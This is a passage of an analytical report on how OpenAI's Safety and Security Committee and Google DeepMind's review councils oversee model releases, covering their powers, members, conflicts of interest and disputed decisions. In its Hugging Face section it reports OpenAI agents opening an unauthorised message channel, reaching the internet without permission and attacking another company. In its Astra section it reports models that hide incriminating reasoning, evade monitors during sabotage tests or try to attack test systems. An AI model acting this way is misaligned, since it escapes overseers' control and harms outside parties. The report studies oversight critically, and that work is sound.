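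Kolter described this power more mildly to O'Brien, as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Kolter may just have been diplomatic, since the memorandum clearly allows the committee to insist on delays.

Under paragraph 13, the company must provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff, technology and other support that it reasonably requires for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. The SSC could in principle get plenty of technical help this way, but the right belongs to the Foundation, so the committee would presumably need the support of the Foundation's board. Analysts on loan from the company might also hesitate to criticise managers they will later work for again.

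Paragraph 14 required OpenAI to have, within a year, at least one "current" Foundation director, besides the SSC's chair, who served only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, this might have required an existing director to give up a seat on the company's board. OpenAI instead added a new director, Paul Christiano, in September 2026. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a very critical assessment of the company's first year under the agreement, accepts that this met the requirement.

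Delaware's terms are nearly the same. The Delaware Department of Justice calls the SSC a "critical decision maker" on safety and security, and lists the same power to halt releases and the same rights for the chair. Its condition on separate directors is simpler, requiring that at least two members of the Foundation's board, including the SSC's chair, not serve on the company's board. Delaware's announcement doesn't mention the contractual approval right, but Not For Private Gain matches it to a paragraph in the state's formal statement. The second agreement therefore seems to let another authority hold OpenAI to these promises while giving the committee few new powers.

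### What OpenAI hasn't published

Neither the contract that creates the approval right nor the agreement on staff and resources is public. The board resolution that set out the SSC's authority, a written consent of 15 September 2024, isn't public either. California's memorandum relies on that resolution but quotes only one phrase from it. Outsiders therefore know that the committee has an approval right but not how it works, such as whether the company has to submit decisions in advance or whether approval needs a majority of the committee.

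Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could clear up much of this by disclosing the relevant wording. It also calls on OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's rights will survive an IPO, which the company is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

The scope of "safety and security" is also unclear. Kolter takes a wide view, telling O'Brien that the committee's subject matter extends from weapons of mass destruction to the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. Some cases are still difficult to classify. Not For Private Gain asks, for instance, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A military contract could clearly affect safety, but the company could also call it an ordinary commercial decision. The committee's approval right applies only to safety and security decisions, so its power depends heavily on who classifies each decision, which the public documents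 don't settle.

### Does the approval right reach training and internal use?

The wording is ambiguous. Paragraph 9 covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", and development surely includes training. The OpenAI Foundation likewise says the SSC governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The Preparedness Framework also covers significant AI agents that only employees use.

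On the other hand, paragraph 11 ends its range of measures with halting a release, which suggests that this is the most drastic step the committee could take. The briefings that OpenAI promised the SSC in 2024 were also about major releases, and the Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use of a model only when the model might get around human oversight.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 leaves the question open. When OpenAI explained in August why it had paused some training, it described the technical safeguards at length but never mentioned the SSC. The committee may have been closely involved, or management may have handled the pause alone. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, which OpenAI calls "blocking". This evaluation is a useful barrier, but independence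 depends on who can let a model through after it fails.

Most plausibly, the SSC may oversee training and internal use and demand better safeguards for them. Its power to order a training run to stop is much less certain. A biosafety committee's authority is clearer because NIH defines when an experiment starts.

### The members and their other interests

OpenAI named four members to the Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, and O'Brien still counted four in November 2025. Christiano joined in September 2026, so the committee presumably has five members now.

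| Member | Role on the company's board | Other posts and interests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Observer | Directs Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department |
| Paul Christiano | Non-voting observer | Advises the US government's AI testing centre; founded the Alignment Research Center; led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Co-founder and chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; owns shares in Cerebras, which has a large contract with OpenAI |
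| Paul Nakasone | Director | Retired US Army general and former commander of US Cyber Command |
| Nicole Seligman | Director | Former executive vice president and general counsel of Sony |

None of the SSC's five members works for OpenAI, which is a big improvement on the committee's first version. But three of them are directors of the company whose models they review. If the SSC decides by simple majority, those three could outvote Kolter and Christiano. Of the SSC's members, the agreements with the states bar only the chair from the company's board. They don't require the second Foundation-only director to sit on the SSC, so OpenAI went further than it had to by giving Christiano a seat.

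D'Angelo's shares in the chipmaker Cerebras are the clearest financial interest among the members. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while D'Angelo, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all held equity in the chipmaker. The link to any particular safety decision is fairly weak, but a Cerebras shareholder benefits if OpenAI keeps growing and buying computing power, and a long halt to a model could slow that growth.

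NIH's rules bar biosafety committee members from voting on projects in which they have a direct financial interest. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires OpenAI to have conflict of interest policies, but has no specific recusal rule for the SSC. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of those policies, so it is hard to know whether D'Angelo would ever have to recuse himself.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

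Christiano seems more likely than most directors to vote for a delay. In a September 2026 statement, Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. Christiano also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and listed slowing development "as necessary" among the steps companies could take on their own. Christiano described the estimates as subjective and said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

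The appointment raises a question about Christiano's other job as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Department of Commerce that evaluates frontier models. In a footnote to its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation promises that, "as a Senior Technical Advisor", Christiano will withdraw from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

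This recusal evidently applies to the government job, since an SSC member who avoided all OpenAI matters would have nothing to do. It stops a director of the OpenAI Foundation from helping the government judge OpenAI or its competitors, but the government loses an expert evaluator. It doesn't stop the government job from influencing the member's decisions on the SSC. A government adviser might find it awkward to block a model that the administration was keen to use, though there is no sign that this has happened.

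As a former research leader at OpenAI, Christiano is less of an outsider than the unaffiliated members of a biosafety committee. Neither the Foundation's announcement nor Christiano's statement mentions whether Christiano still has any financial interest in OpenAI from that work.

The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment was partly a public relations move, because it came during the uproar over the Hugging Face break-in and only weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. Taylor said Christiano's experience and technical judgment would strengthen the board's oversight. Both explanations could be true, and a member chosen partly for publicity still has a full vote. It is less clear how long Christiano can keep that vote, because the memorandum has no rule protecting SSC members from removal. It names Kolter as chair only at the time of the restructuring.

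### Two boards with mostly the same people

The Foundation's board has 11 members, and all except Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. In July 2026, OpenAI appointed two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

The overlap weakens several of the SSC's protections. If the company ignored the committee, the Foundation could remove the company's directors, but nine of the Foundation's 11 board members would be deciding whether to remove themselves or their colleagues. The same nine would have a say on both sides of any dispute over resources between the Foundation and the company. Taylor chairs both boards and runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners". Altman also sits on both boards and has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

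Overlap between the two boards has some advantages. Shared directors learn much more about the business than a separate charity board would, and they can raise a safety concern before it becomes a dispute between two organisations. Paragraph 8 also addresses their conflict of interest by legally requiring them to ignore investors' interests when they decide on safety. The California Attorney General secured annual training for them on their duties to each board, although the company's chief compliance officer helps deliver it.

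The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent too, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Not For Private Gain concedes that OpenAI meets this requirement under a narrow definition of independence, since Altman is the only director who works for the company. But it objects that most directors have other business ties to OpenAI or hold interests in the AI sector.

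The *OpenAI Report Card* goes further, arguing that a year of OpenAI's behaviour has proven that the company won't put its mission ahead of profit. That claim is too strong, given the delays Kolter described in court. But the overlap does mean the committee's authority depends heavily on people who also have a duty to the company, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how they would act if a delay were very expensive.

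### Part-time members and no known staff

Critics have complained about the SSC's resources since the restructuring. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told O'Brien in 2025 that there was reason for cautious optimism, particularly if the committee "is actually able to hire staff". Ten months later the Not For Private Gain report, which Calvin co-wrote, found no public evidence of any staff for the committee's work. The Foundation had hired people to run its grant programmes and general operations, but it hadn't appointed a chief executive. Every member of the SSC was a part-time director.

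The *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as a possible breach of the memorandum, which it reads as requiring the Foundation to staff the SSC properly. But paragraph 13 obliges the company to provide what the Foundation reasonably requires, and doesn't mention staff for the committee. If the Foundation hasn't asked for any, the company may be complying with the paragraph while the SSC has no staff.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered the complaint directly. The closest thing to a reply came during the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, when Taylor was asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

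Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't see the nonprofit as an overseer. That may be a little unfair, because the question was about research, and a body can review a company's work without doing its own research. It still needs people who can check what the company tells it. In 2024 OpenAI promised the SSC regular contact with the company's safety and security teams. This gives the committee access to experts, but they work for the managers it reviews.

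A university's biosafety officer works for the university but is required to report problems to its biosafety committee. OpenAI hasn't announced a comparable post for its Safety and Security Committee.

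## OpenAI: how its safety reviewers have fared in disputed decisions

In the disputes that have become public, OpenAI's safety reviewers fared best when managers brought them a release to approve and worst when executives or staff went ahead without them. Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, which went to trial in spring 2026. The witnesses testified under oath, but Musk owns a rival AI company, and his lawyers had reason to emphasize the worst parts of OpenAI's history.

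### The Deployment Safety Board

Before the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) existed, OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, a major investor. New models were supposed to go to this board before release, but not all of them did.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the committee had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman hadn't told the directors.

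Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified about the model's release in India. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her view that the model wasn't very dangerous, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before its technology became more powerful. Microsoft released the model without waiting for the safety board, and nothing suggests that the board had considered the release and been overruled.

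Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a video deposition shown at the trial that Altman had told her the company's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Murati had the model reviewed anyway, according to a summary by AI Directory. If so, the review happened only because she didn't act on what the chief executive had told her.

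Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave a different account, contending that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review at all, according to Piedmont Exedra. If Murati was talking about the same model, the two versions conflict, and her sworn account deserves more weight than a lawyer's contention. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that his version was true. Schizer replied that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His point seems right, even though Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour.

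Altman's reported answers were general. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes, according to Dupré's *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination*. Molo also asked whether he always told the truth, and Altman replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not" (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). Neither answer addresses Murati's claim about the safety board, and Altman doesn't seem to have replied to it specifically in public. Her claim is still one person's memory of a conversation, and she now runs a competing AI company.

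### The board dismisses Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had far more power than the Deployment Safety Board, because it could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Altman in November 2023 and said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

Tasha McCauley, who voted for the dismissal, testified that the board was worried about lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior executives. The directors weren't trying to stop a particular model, but the Indian release was one of the warning signs, and Altman also hadn't told the board about ChatGPT before its launch. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. McCauley said the directors had little confidence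 that the information they received was good enough for informed decisions.

The board reinstated Altman within days of dismissing him, and McCauley and Toner resigned. The dismissal had coincided with a tender offer that would let employees sell some of their shares, so many of them had money at stake in the company's stability. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Staff sided with Altman, and Microsoft worked to bring him back. An investigation later found no wrongdoing, and Altman rejoined the board in 2024.

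The board clearly had the legal authority to remove Altman, but it lost because it depended on employees and an investor who didn't have to cooperate, and it failed to convince them that he should go. Its one vague public sentence about candour can't have helped.

The SSC might still win a dispute over a model. Removing a chief executive threatens the whole company, whereas a delay of a few weeks does much less damage and gives employees little reason to revolt. A halt of many months would be closer to the situation in 2023, especially just before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The committee would then have to explain itself to the staff, which is hard when its work is confidential.

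### The delays Zico Kolter described

The SSC's disputes have been much less public. In 2025 O'Brien asked its chair, Zico Kolter, whether the committee had ever had to halt or mitigate a release. Kolter declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

On 12 May 2026, about six months after the 2025 interview, Kolter testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for data had held up a model "many other times". Until then, no interventions by the committee were publicly known. The published extracts from his testimony don't date the delays, so some may have happened after the interview.

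The committee prevailed in every case that Kolter described. Not For Private Gain, which is usually critical of OpenAI, called this encouraging. Based on the testimony, it rated OpenAI "compliant" with its promise that the committee can require safeguards or halt a release.

But it's hard to tell how much of a dispute there was, since managers can easily accept a delay that does them little harm. Nobody has disclosed whether the SSC has ever asked for a delay when managers had a finished model, paying customers waiting and a competitor about to launch.

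The requests for data may be more revealing than the formal ones. A committee that simply approved whatever managers sent would have little use for more data, so these requests suggest that the committee sometimes found its briefing inadequate and was willing to delay a model until it was better informed.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI researchers later reported that, on the day Kolter testified, some of the company's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) began exchanging messages through a channel they weren't supposed to have. The Hugging Face break-in happened two months after his testimony.

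The main dates come from Not For Private Gain, OpenAI (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

- **12 May:** The agents begin exchanging messages.
- **Late May:** An internal team notices the messages, and also sees agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. The staff on call decide that the evaluation doesn't need to stop.
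- **4 July:** The agents crash an internal server. OpenAI patches it and resumes its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses that an AI agent has attacked it.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.

OpenAI's staff therefore had some of the relevant information almost two months before the company understood what had happened. Not For Private Gain, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public. In its announcement, OpenAI credits its own security team with discovering the unusual activity and acknowledges that Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack by the time the two companies were in contact.

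The SSC clearly knew about the incident by 21 July. OpenAI said in its announcement that the committee was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on new security controls, which were slowing research. What the committee knew before the attack still isn't public.

The SSC's powers were useless if nobody had told it about the earlier warning signs, because the people on call made the decision that mattered on 27 June. If it did know about them, it apparently let the tests continue, which would raise doubts about its judgment rather than its access to information. It may also have received a reassuring summary from people who sincerely believed it. OpenAI later conceded that, with the benefit of hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

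I don't blame OpenAI's governance for all of this, because Anthropic and Meta, which have quite different reviewing bodies, later disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during testing. Still, OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any rule requiring staff to tell the Safety and Security Committee when a test goes wrong.

### Who paused and released Astra

OpenAI then made several expensive decisions in about six weeks. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, announced on 7 August that it was slowing Astra's development and delaying its release, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it said Astra's safeguards were good enough, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

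OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether management or the SSC made these decisions. Its statements of 18 August and 1 September use "we" throughout. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the company's thinking to Fortune (2026). In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay, but the article doesn't mention the SSC either.

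Management probably made all of these decisions. The Preparedness Framework leaves them to management unless the board steps in, and OpenAI justified the release in the framework's terms. OpenAI was also willing to mention the SSC in July, when the committee was overseeing the incident review. If the SSC had ordered the pause or formally approved the restart, OpenAI would have had an obvious reason to publicize it. Confidentiality could explain the silence, though, and Kolter's testimony about a "final review" suggests that the committee at least looked at Astra before its release.

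Reasonable reviewers could have disagreed about the release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance that tried to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard security tasks and tempted them to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

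OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. A member of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could have accepted that risk because Astra behaved better overall, or asked for a delay because good behaviour is harder to verify in a model that can hide its reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee discussed it.

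A few weeks later OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model for safety reasons, but much weaker evidence about the SSC, because it isn't publicly known who decided that the model fell short. The decision would be the SSC's most important known success if the committee overruled managers who wanted to launch, but the committee may have played no part if managers decided by themselves.

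Managers had other reasons to be careful that autumn. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, twenty House Democrats asked Altman in October to maintain a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed. They evidently did not consider the SSC sufficient oversight.

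### The preparedness team and the dismissed researchers

The SSC has no known staff, so it relies heavily on OpenAI's safety experts. Two disputes in 2026 were about how the company treated those experts.

The first disputed decision concerned the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies having disbanded the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

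The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Constantin notes that nobody disputes the division of work among senior staff, and nobody appears to have lost a job. She argues that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has it, and the SSC might find it easier to question one accountable executive. But someone still has to notice when a cybersecurity result changes the meaning of a self-improvement result, and specialists in separate teams may be worse at noticing this. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it consulted the SSC about the change.

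The second dispute was over OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI defended its firing of AI safety researchers by alleging a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It responded to the researchers' open letter with an internal memo and a public statement, Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

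The letter, addressed to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, responds to several accusations that the three had heard. These may not match OpenAI's formal grounds. Korbak and colleagues gave this account:

- **The leak:** None of them was the source of a news story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. The story had in fact damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs.
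- **Outside contacts:** Korbak followed OpenAI's policies as they then stood, at a time when the company was still working out rules for the investigation. Balesni discussed his work with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- **An executive's email:** Wang had permission to use the account for recruiting and had asked for her access to be removed, but the IT department failed to do it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.
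- **A board-level memo:** Nobody at OpenAI had raised the allegation about sharing this memo with them, so they had had no chance to answer it.

Both sides could be sincere. A company can reasonably dismiss people for mishandling confidential information, and the researchers say the rules were changing as they worked. Outsiders can't see the emails, access logs and memo that would probably settle most of the factual questions.

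The SSC could presumably ask for them. It's less clear that it could reverse a dismissal, since its published powers cover models and safety practices but don't mention personnel. The researchers wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors (which it has since begun to do), preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside experts. They didn't ask for their jobs back. The SSC doesn't seem to have replied publicly, and management's decision appears to stand.

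The dismissals could make the committee less well informed even if OpenAI was right about all three. Balesni's discussions with board members show how directors can learn things that official briefings leave out. Other employees may now avoid such conversations, particularly if they don't know what the three did wrong. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing clear rules, without revealing anything about the individuals.

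### Why few refusals prove little

Kolter's two requests are the SSC's only publicly known formal objections. The low count could mean that the committee is strong enough to deter dangerous proposals, or that it is weak and either is never consulted or approves launches it should have stopped.

Suppose that three companies each plan 20 launches, and each committee delays two of them. The numbers are invented.

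| Committee | Launches that need a delay | How many of those the committee sees | Delays | Unsafe launches that go ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong, so managers fix most problems first | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Timid | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Rarely consulted | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

All three have the same public record. More refusals wouldn't necessarily be a good sign either, since managers might have started proposing worse launches.

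A complete list of decisions would show whether a safety committee is rarely consulted. OpenAI's list would need to include major training runs and internal tests as well as releases. For each one, it would need to show whether the SSC reviewed it and how long before the deadline the committee received the papers. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to suspect gaps in the SSC's review of internal tests. Kolter's testimony suggests that the gaps are smaller for releases, but he did not say how many models were reviewed in total.

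Telling a strong committee from a timid one is harder, because both see everything. Early drafts of launch plans would help, since they could show whether managers added safeguards or moved a date because they expected the SSC to object. If so, the committee was influencing decisions without refusing anything. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra could be an example, but only if the people who made it expected the committee to object.

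Outside experts could also re-examine a sample of the launches that the SSC approved, using the same documents its members had. If the experts would have delayed many of these launches, the committee is probably too reluctant to delay them. The experts would have to judge each launch on what was known at the time, because a good decision can still turn out badly.

Murati's account of an attempt to avoid review, if accurate, is weak evidence that the old Deployment Safety Board had some power, since people rarely bother to get around a committee that approves everything. The evidence is weak because a busy executive might skip even a harmless formality to save time.

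The most direct test of the SSC's independence would be a delay that management strongly opposed. Emails and minutes could show what the launch was worth, who argued against the delay, and whether the SSC kept to its decision. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its powers, and what it learned about the incidents before the Hugging Face attack. It wanted the answers in OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, due by about the end of October 2026 under the agreements with California and Delaware.

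## Google DeepMind: review by the company's own executives

Google DeepMind leaves safety review to its own managers. Its best-known reviewing body, the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), seems to be mostly advisory. A lesser-known forum approves model releases, but Google hasn't published who sits on it.

### Four bodies that are easy to confuse

| Body | Members | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
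| Responsibility and Safety Council | Senior leaders of Google DeepMind, with the chief operating officer and a vice president as co-chairs | Reviews ethics and safety assessments, and recommends whether and how a project should continue |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads it; other members unpublished | Analyses the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and recommends safety measures |
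| Launch Review forum | Unpublished | Approves model releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet | Advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI |

Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a letter to the British government, describes the RSC's role. Google DeepMind (2025) described Legg's council in a post on AGI safety and said the council works closely with the RSC. The other two bodies appear in Google's *Progress Report* (2026).

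Of the four bodies, the AGI Futures Council is the most like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), because it's the only one known to include directors. But it discusses broad subjects such as international standards and technical safety priorities, and it can only make recommendations. Nothing published gives it a role in deciding whether a particular model is safe to launch.

### Who the reviewers work for

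In 2025 the co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who ran the company's responsibility work. The other seats rotate among senior leaders from different teams. Google doesn't seem to have published a full list of members, their terms, or any rule on recusal. It also hasn't announced any member unaffiliated with the company, whereas every biosafety committee must have at least two unaffiliated members.

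Rotation stops one group of managers from controlling the council for years, but members then return to ordinary jobs under the leaders whose projects they have just reviewed. Senior staff presumably hold Alphabet shares too, though a single delayed model would probably matter less to Alphabet than to OpenAI, because Alphabet earns most of its money from other businesses.

The leadership above the council changed in August 2026. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, would take a new role. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis gave up daily operations, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, didn't appoint a successor with the same title. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai.

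Some engineers told Fortune that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. The change may be small for the RSC, since Hassabis worked for Google too, but a co-chair who wants to resist a launch can no longer appeal to a separate DeepMind chief executive. Google doesn't appear to have announced new co-chairs since then.

### Can the RSC block a model?

Google has described the council's power differently over the years. In 2023 it wrote that the RSC "makes recommendations" about whether to go ahead with developing or deploying a model, and about any conditions. The role described there covers more stages than a launch review, but it doesn't include the power to block a model.

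*All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the strongest wording, which comes from an earlier version of Google's safety framework. When tests showed that a model might be nearing a dangerous capability, the response plan had to be "reviewed and approved by appropriate corporate governance bodies". The framework listed the RSC, the AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples, joined by "and/or", so the RSC could approve such a plan but its approval wasn't required.

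In April 2025, Google (2025) told the OECD that the RSC gives feedback during development and that its "decisions inform releases". "Inform" suggests that someone else makes the final decision. According to Google's 2026 report, the Launch Review forum does.

Most likely, the RSC advises and the Launch Review forum decides. The RSC may still be able to stop a project in practice, because few managers would want to ignore the chief operating officer. Google hasn't said publicly whether RSC members also sit on the forum, or who can override the forum if it refuses a release.

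The company also controls the standard that the RSC applies. The council's job is to uphold Google's AI Principles, which in 2023 still ruled out weapons. In 2024, Google DeepMind staff cited that ban in a letter objecting to military contracts, and Google told TIME that it complied with the principles. Google removed the ban in February 2025. An RSC member who had objected to a military project because of the ban would then have lost the basis for the objection, whatever the council's formal powers.

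*Why I left Google DeepMind* is an account by a former employee who campaigned inside the company against an unrestricted military AI deal and wanted the company's ethics commitments "to hold under pressure". Google doesn't seem to have disclosed whether the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) reviews such deals.

### Who approves a safety case

Google DeepMind's safety framework has a stricter procedure for models that reach one of its Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Staff write a safety case for each of these models, arguing that the safeguards have made the risk acceptably low.

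Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 2.0, allowed "general availability" only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. The company's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) confirmed that release required this body's approval. As written, this requirement is stronger than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which doesn't require the SSC's approval. But the body is unnamed, so it could be anyone, including the managers who want to launch.

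The company has revised the framework twice since then. Version 3.0 added "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). The latest version found is 3.1, from April 2026 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). It adds lower thresholds for "significant" harm and divides the process into five steps, from identifying risks to deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It still refers to an "appropriate governance function".

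*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the lower thresholds but called the new governance section "thin". The reviewer complained that the section doesn't identify who can block a deployment or explain what happens when internal teams disagree.

Version 3.1 doesn't treat internal use the same way as release. A model that has reached a threshold needs safeguards against harmful deployment in these cases:

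| Danger | Release outside Google | Use inside Google | Further development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | Yes | No | No |
| Automating AI research, or evading human control | Yes | Only if the use is high-risk | No |

Under Google's misuse rules, its engineers can use a new model that is very good at hacking inside the company without first showing that deployment safeguards have made the risk acceptable. They need to show this only when the model leaves the company. Google applies security against model theft separately, and that security can matter at every stage.

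Google's rules might therefore not cover a case like OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The rules on evading human control could apply, but only if the model had crossed their threshold and Google counted the test as a high-risk deployment.

Even for outside releases, the reviewers have a lot of discretion. They may consider what other companies' models can do. If a rival has already released a similar model with few safeguards, Google can reason that its own release adds little danger. That is often true, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

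Google may also skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if the unnamed governance function accepts the remaining risk. This applies even to a model that has reached a threshold. A small trial may well be a sensible way to find problems, but the exception makes it more important to know who grants it.

### What the reviewers learn, and from whom

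The RSC's greatest strength is probably its access to information. In 2023 Google DeepMind said that a dedicated team worked with researchers to identify each model's risks, then wrote a standard assessment and updated it during development. Google told the OECD that the RSC reviews the early assessment of new capabilities and, later, data on the model's performance. The council can therefore raise a problem while engineers still have time to fix it, whereas OpenAI has promised the SSC briefings mainly on major releases.

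Google also lets outside testers design their own evaluations, and it reports the results to its governance groups. For Gemini 1.5, an earlier model, some testers worked full-time and others one or two days a week.

But in August 2026 Google decided to move much of the staff behind this work. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind in early September for the department that handles lobbying and public policy. According to Drecksler (2026), who summarised a Wall Street Journal story, the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically.

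Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. The campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech also highlighted the fear that the team would lose access in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

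Google made nearly the opposite argument in 2024, when *Building for our AI future* announced that the company was moving responsible-AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Both arguments have some merit. Testers who no longer work for the head of the laboratory may find it easier to report bad news. But a lobbying department has its own reasons to prefer reassuring results, and the RSC needs test results from people who know the models well.

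An earlier reorganization is a reason for caution. Google's Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed AI projects against the AI Principles, moved into global affairs in 2022. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that the company later split the team of about 30 people and moved 90% of it to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but some sources said they hadn't heard how the reviews would continue. A spokesperson would not explain this but called the change a sign of Google's commitment to responsible AI.

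### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

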